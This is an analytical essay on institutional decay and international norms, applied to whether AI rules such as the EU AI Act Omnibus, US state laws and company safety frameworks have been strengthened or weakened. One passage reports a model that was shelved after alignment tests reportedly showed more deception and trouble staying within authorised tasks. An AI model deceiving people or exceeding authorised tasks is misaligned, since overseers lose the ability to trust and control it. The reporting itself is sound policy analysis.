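Overlap can also make it unclear who is responsible. Britain wanted NATO to be Europe's main security institution, while France wanted the European Union's new defence policy to take that role. Their compromises made the agreements between NATO and the EU vaguer than planned, which caused delays and confusion during operations. Duplication also strains governments, because the same 193 have to find money, delegates and attention for every new intergovernmental body.

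Complexity sometimes helps powerful states and sometimes weak ones, and it can strengthen or undermine cooperation, so Alter and Meunier do not conclude that it is harmful on balance. Whether a contradiction between rules lasts depends largely on what governments want. If they broadly agree, their lawyers can write clearer rules, but if they disagree, some will block any clarification.

### When dissatisfied states build or choose a rival

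Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, study what happens when governments and others challenge one multilateral institution by using another. They may move to an existing body or create a new one. The rules or practices of the body they choose must conflict with those of the old institution or significantly modify them. One of their examples of creating a rival is the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency.

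The theory starts with a group that cannot get the change it wants from inside an institution. If the group has no outside alternative, the institution stays as it is. If it has one and others believe its threat to use it, the institution will normally adapt. A contest becomes possible when others do not believe the threat, or when a government or the institution's own bureaucracy can block the change.

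The history of patent rules shows how a rival institution can take over from an established one. In the early 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger patent protection, but developing countries resisted in the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each country had one vote. The rich countries took the subject to the trade talks that produced the World Trade Organization (WTO). The resulting 1994 agreement set minimum standards that all WTO members had to adopt and that the WTO could enforce. WIPO was left to help countries comply with the WTO's rules. Because WIPO had never been closed, it was able to regain some of its role as the place to negotiate patent treaties when the WTO's negotiations stalled years later.

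A second case ended with a better rule. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council added close to a hundred names to a list of people and groups whose assets every country had to freeze. Those listed had no real way to appeal. One of them, a Saudi national named Yassin Kadi, sued in the European courts, and in 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the regulation that carried out the sanctions against him. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. From 2011, her recommendation to remove a name took effect unless the Council's committee agreed unanimously to overrule her. Twenty-six requests for removal had succeeded by 2013, and three had failed.

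Before the ruling the Council had made only minor changes, although governments had been complaining since 2002. So a direct contradiction between two institutions, which looks like decay, gave one of them a reason to repair its rules. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues more generally that a challenge reduces the gains from cooperation at first, but because the challengers lose by it too, it shows that they are serious, which can lead to an accommodation later.

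How often contests end this well is unknown. Morse and Keohane chose their cases to illustrate a concept, and they accept that a challenge may also fail without lasting effect or weaken an institution's authority.

### Does crowding kill institutions?

Institutions that compete for money, members and attention should find it harder to survive in a crowded field. Abbott and colleagues develop this idea with *organisational ecology*, a theory sociologists built by studying populations of organisations such as newspapers, breweries and trade unions. Organisations that need the same resources occupy the same *niche*. When a new type of organisation appears, each additional one makes the type look more normal, so numbers grow quickly. As the niche fills, competition slows the growth and may reverse it.

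The theory also distinguishes treaty-based bodies from private regulators, such as the schemes that certify sustainable timber. Treaty-based bodies are slow to create because many governments have to agree, but most that get started are stable. Private regulators are quick and cheap to set up but more fragile. Private regulators barely existed in 1985, but researchers later counted about 60 transnational institutions in climate policy alone, most of them private schemes or partnerships with public bodies.

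A private scheme that operates alongside many others can compete with them, cooperate with them or move to an area with fewer schemes. Competition does not have to lower standards. Two forest-certification schemes, one rooted in civil society and the other in business, wanted the British government to accept their labels when it bought timber. When the government found the business-backed scheme insufficiently transparent, the scheme had to change how it was run. That change depended on a large buyer checking the schemes before accepting their labels.

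The evidence that competition causes treaty-based organisations to die is weak. Gray expected organisations to do worse in regions with many similar ones, but the number of competitors had no statistically detectable effect on whether they were alive, "zombies" or dead. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that competition may explain deaths after the Cold War, but in her data only 7.6% of organisations died in the 2000s, the second-lowest rate of any decade since 1910, even though there were many more organisations than before.

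Crowding may do more to prevent new organisations from forming than to end existing ones. Abbott and colleagues report that governments founded about 20% fewer international organisations in the early years of this century. The theory's warning about fragility applies mainly to private schemes, which neither dataset includes. The datasets also don't track whole regime complexes, so researchers have to infer a complex's survival from what happens to its members. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds a stable core of old organisations, around which many newer ones form and dissolve. A complex with this structure could last for a very long time even if most of its members did not.

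### What can outlive what

An institution, an instrument and a norm can each disappear while the others remain.

| What survived | What ended | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm | Institution | An office founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs stopped work during the First World War. Efforts resumed between the wars, and the World Health Organization later took on the task. |
| Norm | Instrument | The treaty behind the European Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002, but its members kept trading coal and steel freely under general EU rules. |
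| Instrument | Institution | The League of Nations adopted a convention against slavery in 1926. The League closed in 1946, and the convention is still in force. |
| Instrument | Norm | The 1951 refugee convention kept its wording while European governments found ways to stop potential refugees from reaching their territory. |
| Institution | Instrument | Governments founded the Bank for International Settlements in 1930 to handle German reparations under the Young Plan. The payments soon ended, but central banks still use the bank. |
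| Institution | Norm | The International Monetary Fund outlived the system of fixed exchange rates that it had overseen until 1971. |

The refugee case is the least clear-cut, because governments still accept the principle of protection and many people still receive it. But states are now less expected to let people reach their territory to ask for protection. Alter and Meunier describe how European governments created parallel forums on migration, which gave them language for treating people fleeing persecution as economic migrants.

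These distinctions affect how to interpret an institution's closure. When governments replaced the International Refugee Organization in 1952, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees continued much of its work. Someone who tracked only institutions would have recorded the organization's end and missed that the norm had changed little.

### Signs of decay

*Are international organisations in decline?* (Debre, 2022) adopts a dictionary definition of decline as a "gradual and continuous" loss of strength, numbers, quality or value, so one bad year is not enough. Outsiders can observe six signs of decline, but each can also have a harmless explanation.

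| Sign | What to look for | Harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeal | A legislature or the member states formally end a rule or body | A successor carries on the same duties |
| Postponement | A starting date moves back | The people who must carry out the rule need time to prepare |
| Narrowing | The rule covers fewer actors, acts or cases, through amendment or interpretation | The narrower rule is easier to enforce |
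| Non-enforcement | Known breaches bring no penalty | The authority is getting results through warnings |
| Disuse | Meetings, reports, complaints or citations fall away | The body is dormant and could revive |
| Displacement | Users take their business to a rival | The rival applies the same norm, perhaps more strictly |

Repeal, disuse and displacement correspond roughly to ways organisations die. Postponement matters more for instruments than for organisations, because a law can lose years of effect before it first applies. A single delay may reflect either decay or preparation, but a second or third without progress on the original obstacle is much harder to explain as preparation.

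To detect disuse, Gray's 2026 brief recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own historical baseline. A court that hears three cases a year is probably in decline if it used to hear forty, but not if it has always heard three. Judging displacement requires examining the rival institution's rules. When patent rule-making moved from WIPO to the WTO, WIPO lost ground, but the norm of protecting patents became stronger because countries could now enforce it through trade disputes.

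Repeals are the easiest sign of decay to find because they have a date and a text, while narrowing by interpretation is the hardest. For example, a search for repeals and amendments to the refugee convention would have missed what European governments were doing. Finding that would have required looking at who reached their borders and what happened to them there.

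## Are existing AI rules being strengthened or weakened?

Since January 2025, five of the six signs of decay have appeared in AI governance, often in documents that also added new duties. The sixth, disuse, has not appeared because most AI rules are too new to have fallen out of use. Outright repeals have been rare, and most of the weakening has come from delays, narrower wording and a lack of enforcers.

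### What the EU removed from the AI Act and what it added

The AI Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, arrived only just in time. Talks between the Parliament and the member states failed on 28 April, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the new dates: the technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act.

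| Duty | Before | After | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Postponement |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Postponement |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 | Postponement |
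| Teaching staff about AI | Ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level | Narrowing |
| AI as a safety component | Loosely defined | Excludes functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance | Narrowing |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law applies, with equivalent requirements due by August 2028 | Displacement |

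The postponement will have some permanent effects. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system placed on the market before the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If even one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type are exempt too. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it in 2030 without meeting the requirements. Most software changes constantly, so the number of exempt products will depend on what regulators count as a significant change.

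The Commission originally proposed that high-risk duties for uses such as hiring start six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The final law made December 2027 the fixed start date. This gives companies certainty, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

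Legislators also rejected or cut down several proposals that would have weakened the Act further. The Commission wanted to remove the duty to teach staff about AI, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the final law only softened it. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they had assessed as not high-risk despite their sensitive uses. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* reports that this duty survived, with a shorter registration form. A group of countries led by Germany wanted to move medical devices, toys, lifts and other products out of the Act's direct reach, but succeeded only for machinery.

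The Omnibus added bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A general image generator falls under the bans if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and its provider has not added reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

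The Commission's AI Office gained powers too. It now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, seal records and make the company's promises legally binding. If the company resists, the Office can charge it a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

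The Act's original bans, on practices such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, but the national authorities responsible for most of them received their powers only on 2 August 2026. Enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A company could therefore ignore most of the bans for eighteen months with little risk of a fine under the Act.

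Some critics of the Omnibus think it did not go far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only postponed the problem. The changes do seem cosmetic for the core high-risk requirements, which are mostly intact. But the delay means that people who apply for jobs or loans will wait sixteen months longer for the protection these requirements provide.

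### The late standards

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were due to deliver the AI standards by April 2025, almost two years after the Commission requested them. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The lack of these voluntary standards was enough to delay the start of a binding law.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure. If national members approve a delayed draft at the public enquiry stage, it now skips the final vote, and the committee saves any comments for the next edition. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. A small group also took over the drafts that were furthest behind. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that these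 shortcuts could undermine consensus.

The first result was EN 18286, a standard for the quality-management systems of companies that provide AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said in July that "this standard changes everything". According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision citing it was published. Providers can now obtain a presumption of conformity for their quality management, but not for their systems' accuracy or the quality of their training data, because the other standards are still in development.

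EN 18286 took roughly a year to get from public enquiry to official citation, even with the shorter procedure. At that pace, the remaining draft standards would have to enter public enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be ready when the high-risk duties begin. If they are late again, companies will have a strong argument for another postponement. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on one because the new dates do not depend on the standards, but legislators postponed the old dates even though those did not depend on the standards either.

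On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request is reasonable, since committees are deciding what fairness or accuracy requires, but publishing more documents and answering more comments may also slow the work.

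The gap is wider for general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them and was still pointing companies to the voluntary Code of Practice. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal implementing act, so the Code will probably keep its limited legal effect.

### Washington against the states

The main attempt to weaken AI law in the United States is federal *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. Senator Ted Cruz tried to add it to a budget bill in 2025 through a provision that would have denied a share of $500 million in AI funding to states that regulated AI heavily. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). In December, supporters of preemption failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill.

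President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones within 90 days. It also told agencies to consider withholding grants from those states (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Governors of both parties objected, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Gavin Newsom of California. The president cannot override a state law himself, because that power belongs to Congress (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard*, 2026).

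Agencies were slow to carry out the order. In May 2026 National Law Review reported that Commerce's list had stalled, as had related steps at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission. The White House's March 2026 framework only asked Congress for a single national standard. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it was still unclear in late November whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acted.

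Colorado is the clearest case of a state law losing force. Its 2024 AI Act required companies that used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination and assess the effects of their systems. The legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were probably not the only cause, since Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and the first delay came before Trump's order.

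New York and Illinois, by contrast, adopted the frontier AI laws described earlier, and Connecticut passed a bipartisan bill on AI in employment, consumer systems and platforms for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports this year but plans to reintroduce it. The federal campaign has not stopped states from legislating, though it may have kept some bills from being introduced.

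Preemption would not necessarily weaken the rules for frontier developers. The June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would pair its three-year freeze on state laws with audits every six months. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 90-day violation could cost a company $90 million, far more than the penalty for a single violation in any of the three states. But these federal duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

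A narrower bill from the same two members, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed changing it to *floor preemption*, which would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. But a state law can be weaker in one respect and stricter in another, so someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual duties. For example, if a federal law required audits twice a year and incident reports within fifteen days, Illinois's law would be weaker on audits but stricter on reports.

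*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the main positions on whether federal law should override state AI laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, pointed to state laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. Fiefia objected that three years without state action is "a lifetime in AI". Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues, which makes a federal law that only removes state protections much less likely.

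### How companies rewrote their own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their safety frameworks since January 2025. Each loosened some commitments and tightened others.

| Company | Loosened | Tightened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | In May 2025 it narrowed the insider threats that its security must withstand. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause whenever required safeguards were not ready. | In May 2025 it applied its stricter safeguards to a model for the first time. In February 2026 it promised regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. |
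| OpenAI | In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. | In April 2025 it made AI self-improvement a tracked risk and introduced reports on whether safeguards are sufficient. |
| Google DeepMind | In February 2025 it made some measures conditional on what other developers do. | In February 2025 it added an approach to deceptive models. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, and reviews before some large internal uses. |

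Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that their rivals' behaviour may affect their own precautions. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". When OpenAI announced its April 2025 framework, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

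The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little once a rival has released the same dangerous capability. However, a single careless developer can then give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI limits this by promising to announce any such change, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival, but it makes these judgements itself.

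Anthropic went furthest in its February 2026 revision. It separated the steps it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and moved much of its earlier promise to pause into the second group. It argued that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. That may be true, but the promise Anthropic made at Seoul in 2024 did not depend on what its rivals did.

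Laws now limit how much a company gains by loosening its framework. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, for example, but it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. California's law offers less protection because a company can rewrite the framework that the state enforces.

Companies sometimes hold back a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November,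 according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

Jain's explanation is evidence that a company's own standards can stop a planned release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's published framework can, because the framework's thresholds mostly cover a model's capabilities, and the reported problems were with GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior. Outsiders also cannot tell how many other models were released after nearly failing.

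### How much of this reaches practice?

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2026, looked for evidence in 135 countries that governments carry out their AI policies. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the index with a network of regional experts. According to a summary carried by Zawya, the index found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a framework was active. The figure for the Global South was 45%.

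Most of the growth in AI rules is in soft law, as 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks (76%) are non-binding. Governments also apply weaker transparency rules to themselves than to others. While 58% of countries have some framework on transparency, only 18% require the government to disclose the AI systems it uses. Researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries.

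Countries in the Global South have probably implemented more AI policy since the index's first edition, even though 55% remains unimplemented. New policies take time to carry out, so that rate does not show that implementation is getting worse. These countries covered an average of 2.5 of the index's topics in the first edition and 4.7 in the second. If 45% of the 4.7 are implemented, that is about 2.1 topics per country. The earlier figure could have been higher only if they had implemented more than 85% of their original 2.5 topics, which seems unlikely. This rough estimate assumes that the 45% rate applies evenly across topics.

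The data end in September 2025, before the Omnibus and Colorado's new law, and before California's law took effect. They also record whether a government did something to carry out a policy, not whether the policy worked.

### Can governance in appearance be worse than none?

Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect in the International Governance of AI* that the growth of soft law can do harm. He compares declarations to money, which buys less when a central bank prints more of it without any rise in output. Similarly, when governments sign more declarations without any means of enforcing them, each one has less influence on what companies and officials do. In his account, the warnings about AI are true, but people learn that no one acts on them.

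Floridi calls the result a "governance illusion" and thinks it can leave people worse off than they would be with no governance. The public sees summits and signed agreements and assumes that someone is in charge, so pressure for binding rules falls. Campaigners don't share that assumption, but they spend their limited time drafting principles, and politicians then answer their demands by pointing to the work already under way.

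Floridi objects to *substitutive* soft law, which takes the place of binding rules, but not to *iterative* soft law, which leads towards them. Four features suggest that a text is iterative: a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding successor, duties for named actors, and some monitoring. Floridi judges the UNESCO recommendation and the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits to be substitutive. Only the OECD principles arguably count as iterative, because they have peer reviews and influenced the EU's AI Act. The judgement of the UNESCO recommendation is too harsh on one point, since the recommendation has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation.

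The best evidence against Floridi's argument is the set of commitments that companies made in Seoul, which named their signatories and set a deadline. Sixteen months later, California made the promised frameworks compulsory, and two other states followed. Floridi says that evidence of declarations making binding agreements more likely would disprove the argument, and this sequence comes close. But California's legislators had introduced SB 1047 before the Seoul summit, so they might well have regulated anyway. The commitments probably did more to shape the content of the later laws than to cause them. These are also state laws, so they are little evidence against Floridi's claim about international agreements.

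Floridi offers little direct evidence that empty AI governance has made anyone worse off. One example is Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used an unlawful automated method to claim money back from welfare recipients. But Australia ran most of the scheme before it adopted AI principles in 2019, so the principles can hardly have made the public more willing to accept it. The other evidence is by analogy, such as the legal scholar Oona Hathaway's disputed finding that ratifying human rights treaties is sometimes associated with worse conduct. A proper test would compare similar countries that did and did not sign a declaration, and see which passed binding rules sooner.

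Federal preemption could be a clearer case of harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the 2025 moratorium was that "you can’t preempt something with nothing". Congress could answer that objection with a federal law that demands very little and overrides stricter state laws. People in California would then have less protection than if Congress had done nothing. A federal law that set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones would avoid this problem.

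Binding rules can also look stronger than they are. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work carried penalties, but for its first eighteen months most member states had no authority with the power to impose them.

### Gains and losses by kind of instrument

| Kind | Number | Force since January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laws | Growing, especially in American states | Stronger for frontier developers, later or weaker for AI in hiring and lending |
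| Technical standards | Growing slowly | Slightly stronger, since one European AI standard now has legal effect |
| Company safety frameworks | Growing, partly because laws now require them | Easier to enforce, but some of the promises are weaker |
| Export rules | Frequently rewritten | Strong, but unpredictable |
| Declarations | Growing | Little direct force, with some influence on later laws |

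There are more AI rules than before, but some have become less effective, most clearly declarations and rules about automated decisions. Company safety frameworks have been strengthened in some ways and weakened in others. A regulator can now fine a company for breaking its framework, which nobody could do in 2024, but Anthropic's framework no longer includes the promise that would have been hardest for it to keep.

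Laws on frontier models have grown stronger despite the repeal of Biden's executive order, perhaps because they cover only a few rich companies that already did much of what the laws require. Rules on AI in hiring and lending reach thousands of ordinary businesses, which have more to change and more reason to resist. Colorado and the EU were due to start applying these rules in the summer of 2026, but Colorado replaced its version before it took effect, and the EU postponed its rules until December 2027.

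## What happens to a shared norm when a powerful member leaves it?

Most of the weakening so far has come from small revisions by many governments and companies, but a norm can also lose a powerful supporter all at once. A *departure* occurs when a major actor repeals, refuses or openly breaches a norm it had supported. The United States has done this several times since 2001, over climate, trade and torture. Other countries' responses differed greatly from case to case, so a departure alone does not determine what happens to the norm.

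### Does cooperation need a leader?

In September 1931 Britain, which had led the international gold standard for decades, stopped exchanging pounds for gold. More than twenty countries had followed by the end of 1932. The economist Charles Kindleberger later blamed the chaos of the Great Depression partly on a lack of leadership, since Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States would not. Other scholars developed this into *hegemonic stability theory*, which holds that cooperation depends on a *hegemon*, a country strong enough to set the rules and enforce them. The argument has four steps:

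1. Open markets and stable currencies benefit every country, including those that do nothing to maintain them.
2. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the cost to others.
3. A dominant country gains so much that it will bear most of the cost anyway, and it can reward or punish the rest.
4. When that country weakens or loses interest, no one else gains enough to take its place, and cooperation breaks down.

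Suppose stable trade costs 10 a year to maintain and brings five countries benefits worth 30 in total, shared in proportion to their size. The largest country makes up 40% of the group, so it gains 12 and would pay the whole cost alone if it had to. Two medium-sized countries gain 6 each and two small ones gain 3 each, so none of them would pay 10 alone. If the largest country stops paying, the theory predicts that none of the others will pay either.

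This argument has a gap. In the same example, the two medium-sized countries together gain 12, so they could split the cost and still benefit, provided each trusted the other to pay. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane argues that international regimes can make this kind of cooperation possible.

Keohane starts from the premise that shared interests do not automatically produce cooperation. Two countries may both gain from freer trade, but each faces demands to protect the industries that would lose from it, so their governments have to negotiate and adjust their policies. A regime makes this easier by letting governments see who is keeping the rules, sparing them from renegotiating everything, and bringing them together often enough that cheating now hurts them later. A hegemon often helps to set up a regime, but regimes are easier to maintain than to build, so one can survive its leader's decline.

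Realists, who think power drives international politics, reply that institutions mostly reflect what powerful states want. They add that governments may refuse even a deal that benefits them if a rival would gain more. Evidence rarely settles this dispute, because when a regime survives its leader's departure, the remaining members might have cooperated even without the regime.

Both theories are mainly about leaders in decline, but the United States was near the height of its power when it rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001. A country that leaves while it is still strong can press or tempt others to follow more easily than a weakened one can. It can also rejoin later.

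### Disputing a norm or rejecting it

Whether a norm weakens may depend on what its challengers say about it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish two kinds of dispute. In a dispute over *application*, governments accept a norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a dispute over *validity*, someone denies that the norm should bind anyone. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes over application are normal and often make a norm clearer, while disputes over validity tend to weaken it.

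One case is the "responsibility to protect", a norm that UN members adopted in 2005. It says that every state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and that other countries should step in if a state massively fails to do so. When Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone in 2008, France's foreign minister wanted to invoke the norm, but other governments disagreed. The dispute established that the norm does not cover natural disasters unless the government itself is responsible for massive harm to its people.

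In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and by the end of the decade it had stopped. American pressure was a major reason. US law allowed the government to ban seafood imports from countries that broke the rules and to deny them fishing rights in American waters. By 1988, however, the United States had ended all foreign fishing rights in its waters, so it could no longer threaten to withhold them. Whaling countries also moved from disputing the details of the ban to arguing that hunting plentiful species is legitimate. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the Commission in 2019 to do the same.

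The distinction can mislead when used as the only test. Hardly any government denies the responsibility to protect, yet vetoes in the UN Security Council blocked action over Syria. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann accept that constant breaches eventually destroy a norm, whatever governments say about it. Open rejection may also do less harm than it seems. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* points out that governments almost always explain why they reject a norm, and that these explanations confirm the norm exists and can help settle its meaning.

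A later book, *International Norm Disputes* (2023), compares six cases and reaches much the same conclusion, but adds that even disputes over a norm's application do damage if they become permanent. It also examines why disputes turn to a norm's validity. In the four contemporary cases, which include whaling and torture, the cause was challengers' view that the international institution's procedures were unfair. In the two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered more.

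Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, find that challengers usually need to be stronger than a norm's defenders to succeed. If they are, a precise norm is abolished when the circumstances around it are changing, because no one can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable circumstances survives with a smaller scope.

Precision can weaken a rule. A rule from the 1930s required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship. Aircraft and armed merchant ships made this extremely dangerous for the submarine, and the wording left little room for compromise. Both sides in the Second World War largely ignored the rule.

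In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examine this rule and three other norms that scholars had declared dead or dying. They conclude that norms seldom "cease to exist in any form", and that governments instead modify them, replace them or no longer need them. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a norm dying, since a rule that survives in modified form does little for a sailor torpedoed without warning. But Percy and Sandholtz are right that norms can recover from long periods of non-compliance, so a few years of violations are weak evidence that a norm is finished.

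### How one departure can lead to others

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a way to work out whether others will follow when one member abandons a norm. A person's *threshold* is the share of a group that must do something before that person does it too. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99, so all 100 end up rioting. If someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, only one person riots, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

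The model can also describe members leaving a norm. Suppose five countries follow a norm, each with a weight, such as its share of the group's trade or emissions. Compliance is the total weight of the countries still following the norm, so it starts at 100.

| Country | Weight | Stays while compliance is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | Leaves for its own reasons |
| B | 20 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 50 |
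| D | 10 | 55 |
| E | 10 | 65 |

1. A leaves, and compliance falls to 60.
2. E needs 65, so it leaves, and compliance falls to 50.
3. D needs 55, so it leaves, and compliance falls to 40.
4. C needs 50, so it leaves, and compliance falls to 20.
5. B needs 30, so it leaves too, and no one follows the norm any more.

Now suppose a law obliges E to stay. Compliance holds at 60 after A leaves, which is enough for B, C and D. The result depends heavily on which country the law binds:

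| Country that the law binds | Final compliance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| B | 20 |
| C | 40 |
| D | 50 |
| E | 60 |

Binding E preserves three times as much compliance as binding B, although E has half B's weight. A government that wants to protect this norm should therefore focus first on the least committed members, even if they are small.

Small changes to the numbers also produce very different results. If E's threshold were 60 instead of 65, no one would follow A out, and compliance would hold at 60 without any law. If regions of A worth 5 points kept following the norm after its national government left, again no one would follow, and compliance would hold at 65. If any one country other than A left, no others would follow, much as the hub network described earlier survives the loss of a spoke.

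Granovetter warns against inferring what people want from what their group does. All five countries left, but this doesn't show that they had all turned against the norm, because B would have stayed if compliance had been at least 30 points.

If A came back, compliance in the model would rise to 40, which is enough for B to rejoin, and then C, D and E would follow. But if Keohane is right that regimes are harder to create than to maintain, countries may need higher compliance to rejoin than they needed to stay. If B required 45 points to rejoin, compliance would stay at 40.

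All of this assumes that each country either complies or does not, can see what the others are doing, and has a fixed threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relax the last assumption by replacing the fixed threshold with a probability. Applied to the five countries, where L is compliance, T is a country's threshold and m sets how sharply it reacts:

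probability of staying = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

With m = 0.2, one of the values Macy and Evtushenko use, E has a 27% chance of staying when compliance falls to 60. But D, whose threshold is 55, now has a 27% chance of leaving at that level, even if a law keeps E in. In their simulated groups, a little randomness made outcomes less sensitive to small gaps between thresholds. That would make this norm more fragile, because a gap stops the departures from spreading, and one unexpected exit could set them off again.

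When a member leaves, some countries defend the norm more strongly, and others demand better terms for staying. The least realistic assumption is therefore that countries respond only by staying or leaving.

### Kyoto and Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed at least 55 countries to ratify, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1%. When President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, the other industrialised countries accounted for the remaining 63.9%, so the treaty could not take effect if countries with another 9 percentage points also stayed out.

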